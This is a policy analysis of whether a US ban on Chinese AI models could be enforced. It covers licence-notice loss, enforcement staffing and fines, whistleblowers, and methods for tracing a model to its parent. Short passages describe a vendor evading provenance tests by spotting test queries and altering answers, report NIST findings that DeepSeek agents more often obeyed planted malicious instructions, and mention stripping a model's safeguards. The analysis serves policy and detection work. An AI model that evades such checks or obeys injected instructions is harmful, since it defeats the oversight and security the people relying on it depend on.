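Developers of smaller projects often lose track of a model's name and licence conditions. The licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, for example, restrict some uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to include the terms. Licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use but require anyone who redistributes the material to keep the licence text and copyright notice.

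*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, checking that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it. Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 35.5% replaced restrictive terms with looser ones or otherwise conflicted with the model's licence. Only 0.4% of links from models with special AI licences led to an application with the same kind of licence.

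The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. Using two existing tables of which licences are compatible, they found conflict rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. Those tables were designed for ordinary software and mostly miss the conditions in AI licences, so they probably understate the problem. But the new table behind the 35.5% relies on the researchers' own reading of licences that courts have rarely interpreted.

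Licences also change when developers build one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the new model's licence differed from the original's in about 15% of 320,065 cases, and that most changes were towards looser terms. Some of these changes may be lawful, because a developer can obtain separate permission. The researchers suggest that pressure to be open outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

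*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examines licences that require little more than keeping the licence text and a notice. When a model came with both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. The documents were usually missing before the model reached an application, since 95.8% of the models checked lacked the full licence text.

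Most of the omissions look like carelessness. The developers published code that named the model, which let the researchers count the omissions. GitHub projects are also a poor sample of companies, because many come from hobbyists and academics, and a company's private software does not appear there.

The findings still matter for a partial restriction that depends on labels. A rule might require every derivative of Qwen to carry a notice of its origin. If developers treated that notice as they treat licence notices, it would disappear within a step or two, and a firm buying the final product could report in good faith that it had no Chinese model. Penalties would give vendors a better reason to keep the label, but they could not restore one that an earlier developer had dropped.

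### Why some of these practices lasted

| Case | What outsiders could see | Gain from the practice | Lawful alternative | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China | Total computing power, but not reliable locations | Mining income, helped by cheap electricity | Moving the machines abroad | Miners whose whole business the ban covered |
| CFC-11 in China | Extra gas in the atmosphere | Cheaper and better foam | Other foaming agents | Chemical producers and foam makers |
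| AI chips in China | Some shipments, payments and company records | Scarce chips at high prices | Licensed chips, and rented access abroad before the new rule | Traders and their customers |
| Composer 2 | The base model's name in network traffic | Credit for building the model | Naming the base model at launch | One AI software company |
| Dropped licence terms | Public code | Little beyond saved effort | Copying the notice | Developers of open-source projects |

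Some secret businesses continued after they were discovered. Data on cryptocurrency mining in China have been public since 2022, but mining has continued and its computing power has grown. CFC-11 emissions, by contrast, returned to their earlier level within about two years of the announcement that they had risen. The availability of substitutes helps explain the difference. A foam maker could switch to another chemical and keep its factory and customers, while a miner who wanted to obey the law had to leave the country or close. Mining also offered more profit as the industry expanded.

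Foam makers used CFC-11 illegally even though they had lawful substitutes throughout, and EIA's contacts described its use as normal in their industry. This fits the economic account in which firms that expect no penalty will break the law for even a small gain.

A company choosing between Qwen and an American open model might face a similarly small difference in cost. Without inspections, it might still use Qwen even though the American model was available. But the foam makers admitted their conduct to strangers, which suggests they had little fear of customers, lawyers or officials. A large American software vendor would have more to lose if a customer discovered Qwen in its product, and more employees who could report it.

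Miners and chip smugglers would have lost most or all of their income by giving up the forbidden activity. For many firms, an AI model is only one input, so they would have less reason to take the same risk. A start-up that had built its main product on a modified Chinese model would be closer to the miners' position, although it might still rebuild the product on a lawful model or move abroad.

### The cases nobody found

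Evasion is documented only when someone discovers it, so the known cases overrepresent practices that leave traces. They leave out firms that evaded without being caught and firms that quietly complied. These cases can show that evasion happens and how it was discovered, but not what share of firms evade.

Suppose 1,000 firms used Chinese models before a ban and 50 continue in secret. Forty run the model on their own servers, where each has a 1% chance of being discovered. The other ten use hosts abroad, where payment records raise the chance to 30%. On average, investigators would uncover three firms using foreign hosts and fewer than one running its own copy. Newspapers would report that evasion mostly went through foreign hosts, although 80% of the evading firms used their own servers. The 950 firms that complied would probably receive no coverage.

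CFC-11 is an unusual case because scientists measured total emissions before looking for the companies responsible. By comparing those emissions with what inspectors had seized, they could see that official cases missed most of the production. Bitcoin's total computing power gave researchers a similar but partial check. Smuggled chips had no equivalent, so estimates of their number range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Secret users of an AI model would be even harder to count, because copying a file leaves no missing stock and requires no shipment.

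## Who could detect violations, and how often

To deter firms, an agency has to find some of the secret users of an AI model, though it doesn't have to count them all. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would do most of this work. BIS enforces export controls and houses the supply-chain office that banned Kaspersky. Federal purchasing officials and the Justice Department would deal with firms that sell to the government.

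### Larger fines, few investigators

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 criminal investigators in 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. In the previous fiscal year, the bureau brought nearly 70 administrative enforcement actions. Of these, 42 only denied export privileges to people already convicted in court, leaving fewer than 30 others.

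Much of the bureau's work starts from goods crossing a border. The same document reports more than 2,600 seizures in that year and over 1,440 checks on foreign buyers. A downloaded model doesn't pass through a port, and the bureau acknowledges that electronic transfers of technology take extra scrutiny to detect.

The enforcement unit's budget grew from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to $122 million in 2026, which pays for 299 positions. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to a House committee, bureau head Kessler (2026) asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. Congress may provide less, since the whole bureau requested $303 million for 2026 and received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

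Fines have risen much faster than staff. Kessler put the bureau's penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. A few cases against large companies account for much of the recent penalties, including a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems and a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials in February 2026.

Peters (2026), the official who runs the enforcement unit, testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the legal maximum for these fines was about $374,000 or twice the value of the unlawful transaction, whichever is higher, and called it too low to deter. The supply-chain office works under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which uses the same formula with almost the same dollar figure. Deliberate violations can also lead to criminal charges under either law.

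Under this formula, a host and a self-hosting firm face very different maximum fines. A company that downloads Qwen pays nothing for it, so its maximum would probably be $374,000 per violation. If the company gains $100,000 a year from the model, that fine deters it only if the chance of paying is at least 27%. If it gains $700,000, even a fine it was sure to pay would not be enough unless the government counted multiple violations. A host that sells access to the same model could owe twice its sales. At a 20% profit margin, a 10% chance of the maximum fine would cancel the host's expected profit.

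The bureau also has to be willing to act. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to the Commerce Department citing reports that BIS had held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. DeepSeek was already famous, so detection was not the obstacle. BIS had made no additions to the list since 9 October 2025, after more than 460 in each of 2022 and 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, but anyone can check that count against the published notices.

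### The office that could restrict hosts

BIS's supply-chain office, which could forbid American companies to host Chinese models, is smaller than the enforcement unit. It received 104 positions in fiscal 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO also found that 9% of positions across the bureau were vacant and that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan.

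Since it opened in March 2022, the office has banned one company's products and written one industry-wide rule, on connected vehicles. The Commerce Department's *Final Determination* (2024) against Kaspersky has a 2021 case number, which suggests that action against a single supplier took about three years. Freifeld and Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* that the administration pushed out the office's director in January 2026, shortly after the department dropped a plan to restrict Chinese drones. Kessler told Congress in July that the office was concentrating on vehicles and needed no more staff, though BIS would consider rules for other sectors later. A rule on AI hosts would need time from the same staff.

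Under the vehicle rule, a small office can oversee an industry because companies check their own products. Since March 2025, they have filed signed declarations of compliance through a BIS online portal, so the office can spend its time on doubtful ones. Kessler said that several car makers had decided to remove Chinese or other foreign-adversary technology from their American models after talking to the bureau. He has an interest in presenting the rule as a success, but car makers cannot hide their products from a regulator, and neither can large cloud hosts.

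### Government buyers

Since the summer of 2026, a separate Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order has barred civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and required them to remove any already in use, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). An agency that wants an exception must apply 60 days ahead with a compelling justification. DHS published the order only on 20 October, months after issuing it, so until then it could have influenced only firms that already knew about it.

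The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), so an American vendor that built its software on DeepSeek's weights could lose federal customers. Analysts expected the ban to affect the choices of software firms and cloud providers well beyond government, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

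DHS used a 2018 law that lets it exclude suppliers from civilian agencies. The Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same for their own systems. Mondaq's *DNI issues first FASCSA exclusion and removal order against Acronis AG* describes the first use of that power, against a software company. These orders need few investigators because the government controls the purchase. GSA, which runs the government's online catalogue, automatically hides products covered by these orders. The catalogue lists suppliers by name, but it won't show that an American company's coding assistant runs on Kimi unless somebody has recorded it.

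Defence contractors show how easily that information is lost. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complains in a letter that large contractors use Cursor's Kimi-based tools to write software for the Defense Department (Cotton, 2026). He says the department already bars its contractors from using DeepSeek, and he wants a government-wide ban on contractors' use of further Chinese models.

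Such a ban would probably work through certifications, as Section 889 does for Huawei equipment. A contracting officer would see a signed statement but seldom the model itself. If the statement were false, the Justice Department could sue under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The firm would be liable only if it knew the statement was false, but the law counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so a contractor could not protect itself by refusing to ask its software vendor which model the vendor used.

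### A rough estimate of the odds

No agency enforces a general rule on AI models, so an estimate of p has to rely on export control data. BIS brought about 70 administrative actions in one year and processed 30,500 licence applications in 2025. That is 0.23 actions per 100 applications, but a firm can file more than one application. If the average applicant filed ten, there were 3,050 applicants and about 2.3% of them faced an action. Excluding the 42 orders against people already convicted lowers the figure to 0.9%. The average of ten is a guess, and the two counts come from different years. Many exporters also never need a licence, so the true rate per exporter is probably lower.

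A firm that breaks the rules is more likely to face a case than the average firm, because the agency's cases are mostly against violators. If one applicant in ten broke a rule, a rate of 0.9% for all applicants would mean about 9% for violators. Nobody knows the real share of violators, so their actual rate cannot be calculated from the records.

Suppose BIS assigned ten investigators to AI models and gave each of them ten cases, the top of the normal range at the FBI. If a case takes two years and half of all cases end in a penalty, the team would impose 25 penalties a year. The table shows what those penalties could achieve under rules of different breadth, using invented figures for the number of violators and their sales.

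| Who the rule covers | Firms breaking it | Yearly chance of a penalty | Maximum fine per firm | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm using a restricted model | 20,000 | 0.125% | $374,000 | about $470 |
| Software vendors, each selling $1m of affected products | 2,000 | 1.25% | $2m | $25,000 |
| Hosts and routers, each earning $5m from restricted models | 100 | 25% | $10m | $2.5m |

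An expected penalty of $470 a year would not deter a firm that saves $100,000. If the government treated every month of use as a separate violation, the expected penalty would rise to about $5,600, which is still far too low. A host with $5 million in sales and a 20% margin earns $1 million from the restricted models, so it would drop them.

Reassigning more staff would not make the broadest rule an effective deterrent. If BIS devoted all 70 of its yearly enforcement actions to users of AI models, a $374,000 fine could deter firms that gain $100,000 from breaking the rule only while fewer than about 260 firms were breaking it. With more violators, enforcement would be swamped, and each firm's chance of being fined would be too low to deter it.

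### What hosts, routers and vendors can see

Hosts and routers have records of which customers used which models. A software vendor that trained Qwen further has the training files and usually several engineers who worked on them. These firms can comply with a rule by no longer offering a model, and their customers then lose access whether or not they agree with the rule.

A cloud company knows much less about customers who rent plain servers. It can identify the account holder and the hardware, but it does not normally inspect the files a customer loads. Requiring cloud companies to verify customers' identities would help an investigator who already suspected a firm, but it would not reveal which customers were running Qwen.

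Repositories such as Hugging Face could remove restricted models and would have some record of downloads. But other sites and file-sharing networks also carry copies, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Removal would mainly make it harder to find updates and new releases from a trusted source.

Payments to foreign hosts leave a record, but the amounts are often small. Tom's Hardware lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Fable 5 at $50. A firm that generated a billion output tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable 5 but only $870 for V4-Pro, which could pass unnoticed on an employee's expenses.

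The European Union also focuses on a small number of companies. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers that put general-purpose models on the European market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers do not apply to a company that only runs Qwen for its own staff, so the AI Office has no need to look for such companies. A Chinese laboratory without European assets might refuse to pay a fine, and the Commission would then depend on European hosts and vendors to keep the model off the market.

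### Employees, customers and insurers

A firm's own staff may be more likely than an agency to expose it. Suppose n employees know about a restricted model and each has a chance r of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r at 1%, the chance of a report is 3% if three people know, about 10% if ten know and about 40% if fifty know. All three are far above the 0.125% in the table, although the government would still have to act on the report. Concealment therefore appears much easier for a five-person start-up than for a bank. Colleagues who all like the model may not decide independently whether to report, which would lower the chance.

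Paying whistleblowers could raise r. A whistleblower whose False Claims Act case succeeds normally receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. If a court put the government's loss on a contract at $1 million, the firm would owe $3 million before penalties, and the whistleblower could receive $450,000 to $900,000. That is several times what an engineer might lose by being dismissed. The law covers only claims on government money, so it would not help expose a retailer with no federal business. BIS can also pay informers under the export control law, but a ban on using a model inside the United States would usually not be an export matter.

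Customers need no legal power to ask suppliers which AI models they use. Large buyers commonly send software suppliers a security questionnaire, which could easily include a question about Chinese models. They have some security reason to ask. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). A supplier that lied could face a lawsuit for breach of contract, which gives suppliers an incentive to answer truthfully even if the customer never checks.

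TechRepublic advises companies to keep an inventory of every model, with its source, version, licence, hosting location and file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. An auditor could identify an exact copy of a published Chinese model in seconds by comparing hashes. But a company could hide a model by leaving it out of the inventory, or change its hash with one round of further training.

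Insurers would probably find out later still. A cyber insurer could ask applicants whether they use restricted models and refuse to pay a claim if the answer turned out to be false. It would have reason to investigate only after a breach, when it stood to lose money, so a company that was never breached could keep using the model and stay insured.

The disclosure plan that officials discussed in November would add another statement that someone could prove false. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false denial on a website would carry some legal risk.

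### Tracing a model to its parent

Researchers can often show that one model descends from another even after the hash has changed. A model's weights are large tables of numbers arranged in layers. Training normally starts from random values, so models trained from scratch by different laboratories end up with unrelated tables even if they answer questions alike. Further training of an existing model usually changes the numbers only a little, so much of the original pattern survives.

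An investigator with access to both sets of weights can compare those patterns directly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes several ways to do so, including one that checks whether simple statistics of each layer rise and fall together in the two models. Its own method compares the main directions along which each layer's numbers vary, with the aim of separating unrelated models from models in the same series and from models that share one base. *modelDNA* (2026) uses only a sample of the weights, which would matter for a model with trillions of parameters, and also tries to identify the ingredients of a merged model.

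A regulator without a search warrant or subpoena could usually test only the text that a product returns. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes watermarks, which a developer plants in a model before release to make it respond in a recognisable way, from fingerprints, which are traits a model acquires in ordinary training that an investigator can look for. American officials could not plant a watermark in Qwen. Moonshot might mark its models because it wants a share of hosts' revenue, but it would have little reason to help the US government ban them.

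Among the output tests, the best reported result comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Language models remember text from late in training better than text from early on. For more than 40 further-trained versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, the researchers estimated how likely each version was to produce particular passages from the original training data, then checked whether those likelihoods followed the order in which the original model had seen the passages. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a match from an unrelated model was on the order of one in 100 million or less.

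A very low false-positive rate matters when a regulator tests many products. Suppose 100 of 10,000 products descend from a restricted model, and a test catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The regulator would accuse 99 innocent vendors along with the 95 guilty ones. With a false-positive rate of one in 100 million, it would almost certainly accuse no innocent vendors.

The method would be hard to apply to Chinese models, however. It requires the original training data and their order during training. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have published both, but most commercial laboratories have not. The largest model in the experiment had 12 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many.

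Other output tests need less information about the original model, but a vendor might defeat them. *Stemma* (2026) compares a suspect product's answers with predictions from the original model, and an investigator with the published weights could do the same. The method assumes that nobody has adapted the product to evade the test by detecting the test questions or altering its answers to them. That assumption is reasonable for a careless vendor, but one facing a large fine would have reason to try both.

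Distillation is harder to trace. If a company trains a model from random values on Qwen's answers, the model has no inherited weights for an investigator to compare. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by processing an existing model, for example by training it further or storing its numbers less precisely. A distilled model falls outside that definition unless it also started from the original's weights. American laboratories can look for distillation of their closed models in customer records, but a company that distils Qwen on its own servers creates no records at Alibaba.

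### Could the government prove it in court?

The government could probably detect a violation involving a derivative that keeps most of its parent's weights. With a subpoena, investigators could ask for the weights, the training code, download logs and messages between engineers. Engineers may also have left the base model's name in their software, as Cursor's did. A weight comparison could then confirm what the documents showed.

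In a civil case the government would have to show that descent was more likely than not. In a criminal case it would have to prove both descent and the defendant's intent beyond reasonable doubt. A vendor could plausibly argue that it had bought the model from another company and did not know its origin, since notices of origin often vanish as developers build on one another's models. Federal judges also consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate before admitting the testimony, so a test that researchers had tried only on small, cooperative models would be open to challenge.

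Defining a derivative model could be harder than proving where its weights came from. A court might accept that a merged model contains some of Qwen's weights and still have to decide whether a 10% share makes it a Qwen derivative. One possible threshold is in the European Commission's guidelines, which generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. That rule determines who has legal duties, and an American ban would probably set a stricter threshold. A measurable threshold would still be easier to litigate than a phrase such as "based on".

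The government might therefore be able to prove many violations that it could not have discovered on its own. To investigate a firm's private copy of a model, it would first need a reason to seek a subpoena, which an employee's report or a false answer to a customer could provide.

### What a ban needs to reach

The argument that a ban would be close to unenforceable, which Tom's Hardware also makes, is based on what a determined company can do with its own copy of a model. The article notes that payment restrictions and app removals would still hinder people who use the developer's own service, and that checks on cloud customers would make it harder to host a model through a subsidiary.

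A rule on intermediaries could greatly reduce use without reaching private copies. Suppose 20,000 firms use Chinese models, 18,000 through hosts, routers or purchased software and 2,000 on their own machines. The rule would cut off all lawful supply to the 18,000. If one in ten of them moved to private copies or foreign hosts, 3,800 users would remain, a fall of 81%. If half of them did, 11,000 would remain, a fall of 45%. In either case, the regulator would not have to investigate any users.

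Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published its weights if the controls apply at the right chokepoints. For Chinese models inside the United States, the hosts are the most obvious chokepoint, especially for the largest models.

Whether a fall of 45% or 81% is enough depends on the purpose of the rule. If officials want fewer American companies to depend on Chinese suppliers, each firm that switches helps. If they want to keep a model that can build cyberattack tools away from criminals, a rule on hosts achieves much less. Someone planning an attack can download the weights, remove the safeguards and rent a server under a false name. That person is already risking a much longer prison sentence than any rule on AI models would bring.
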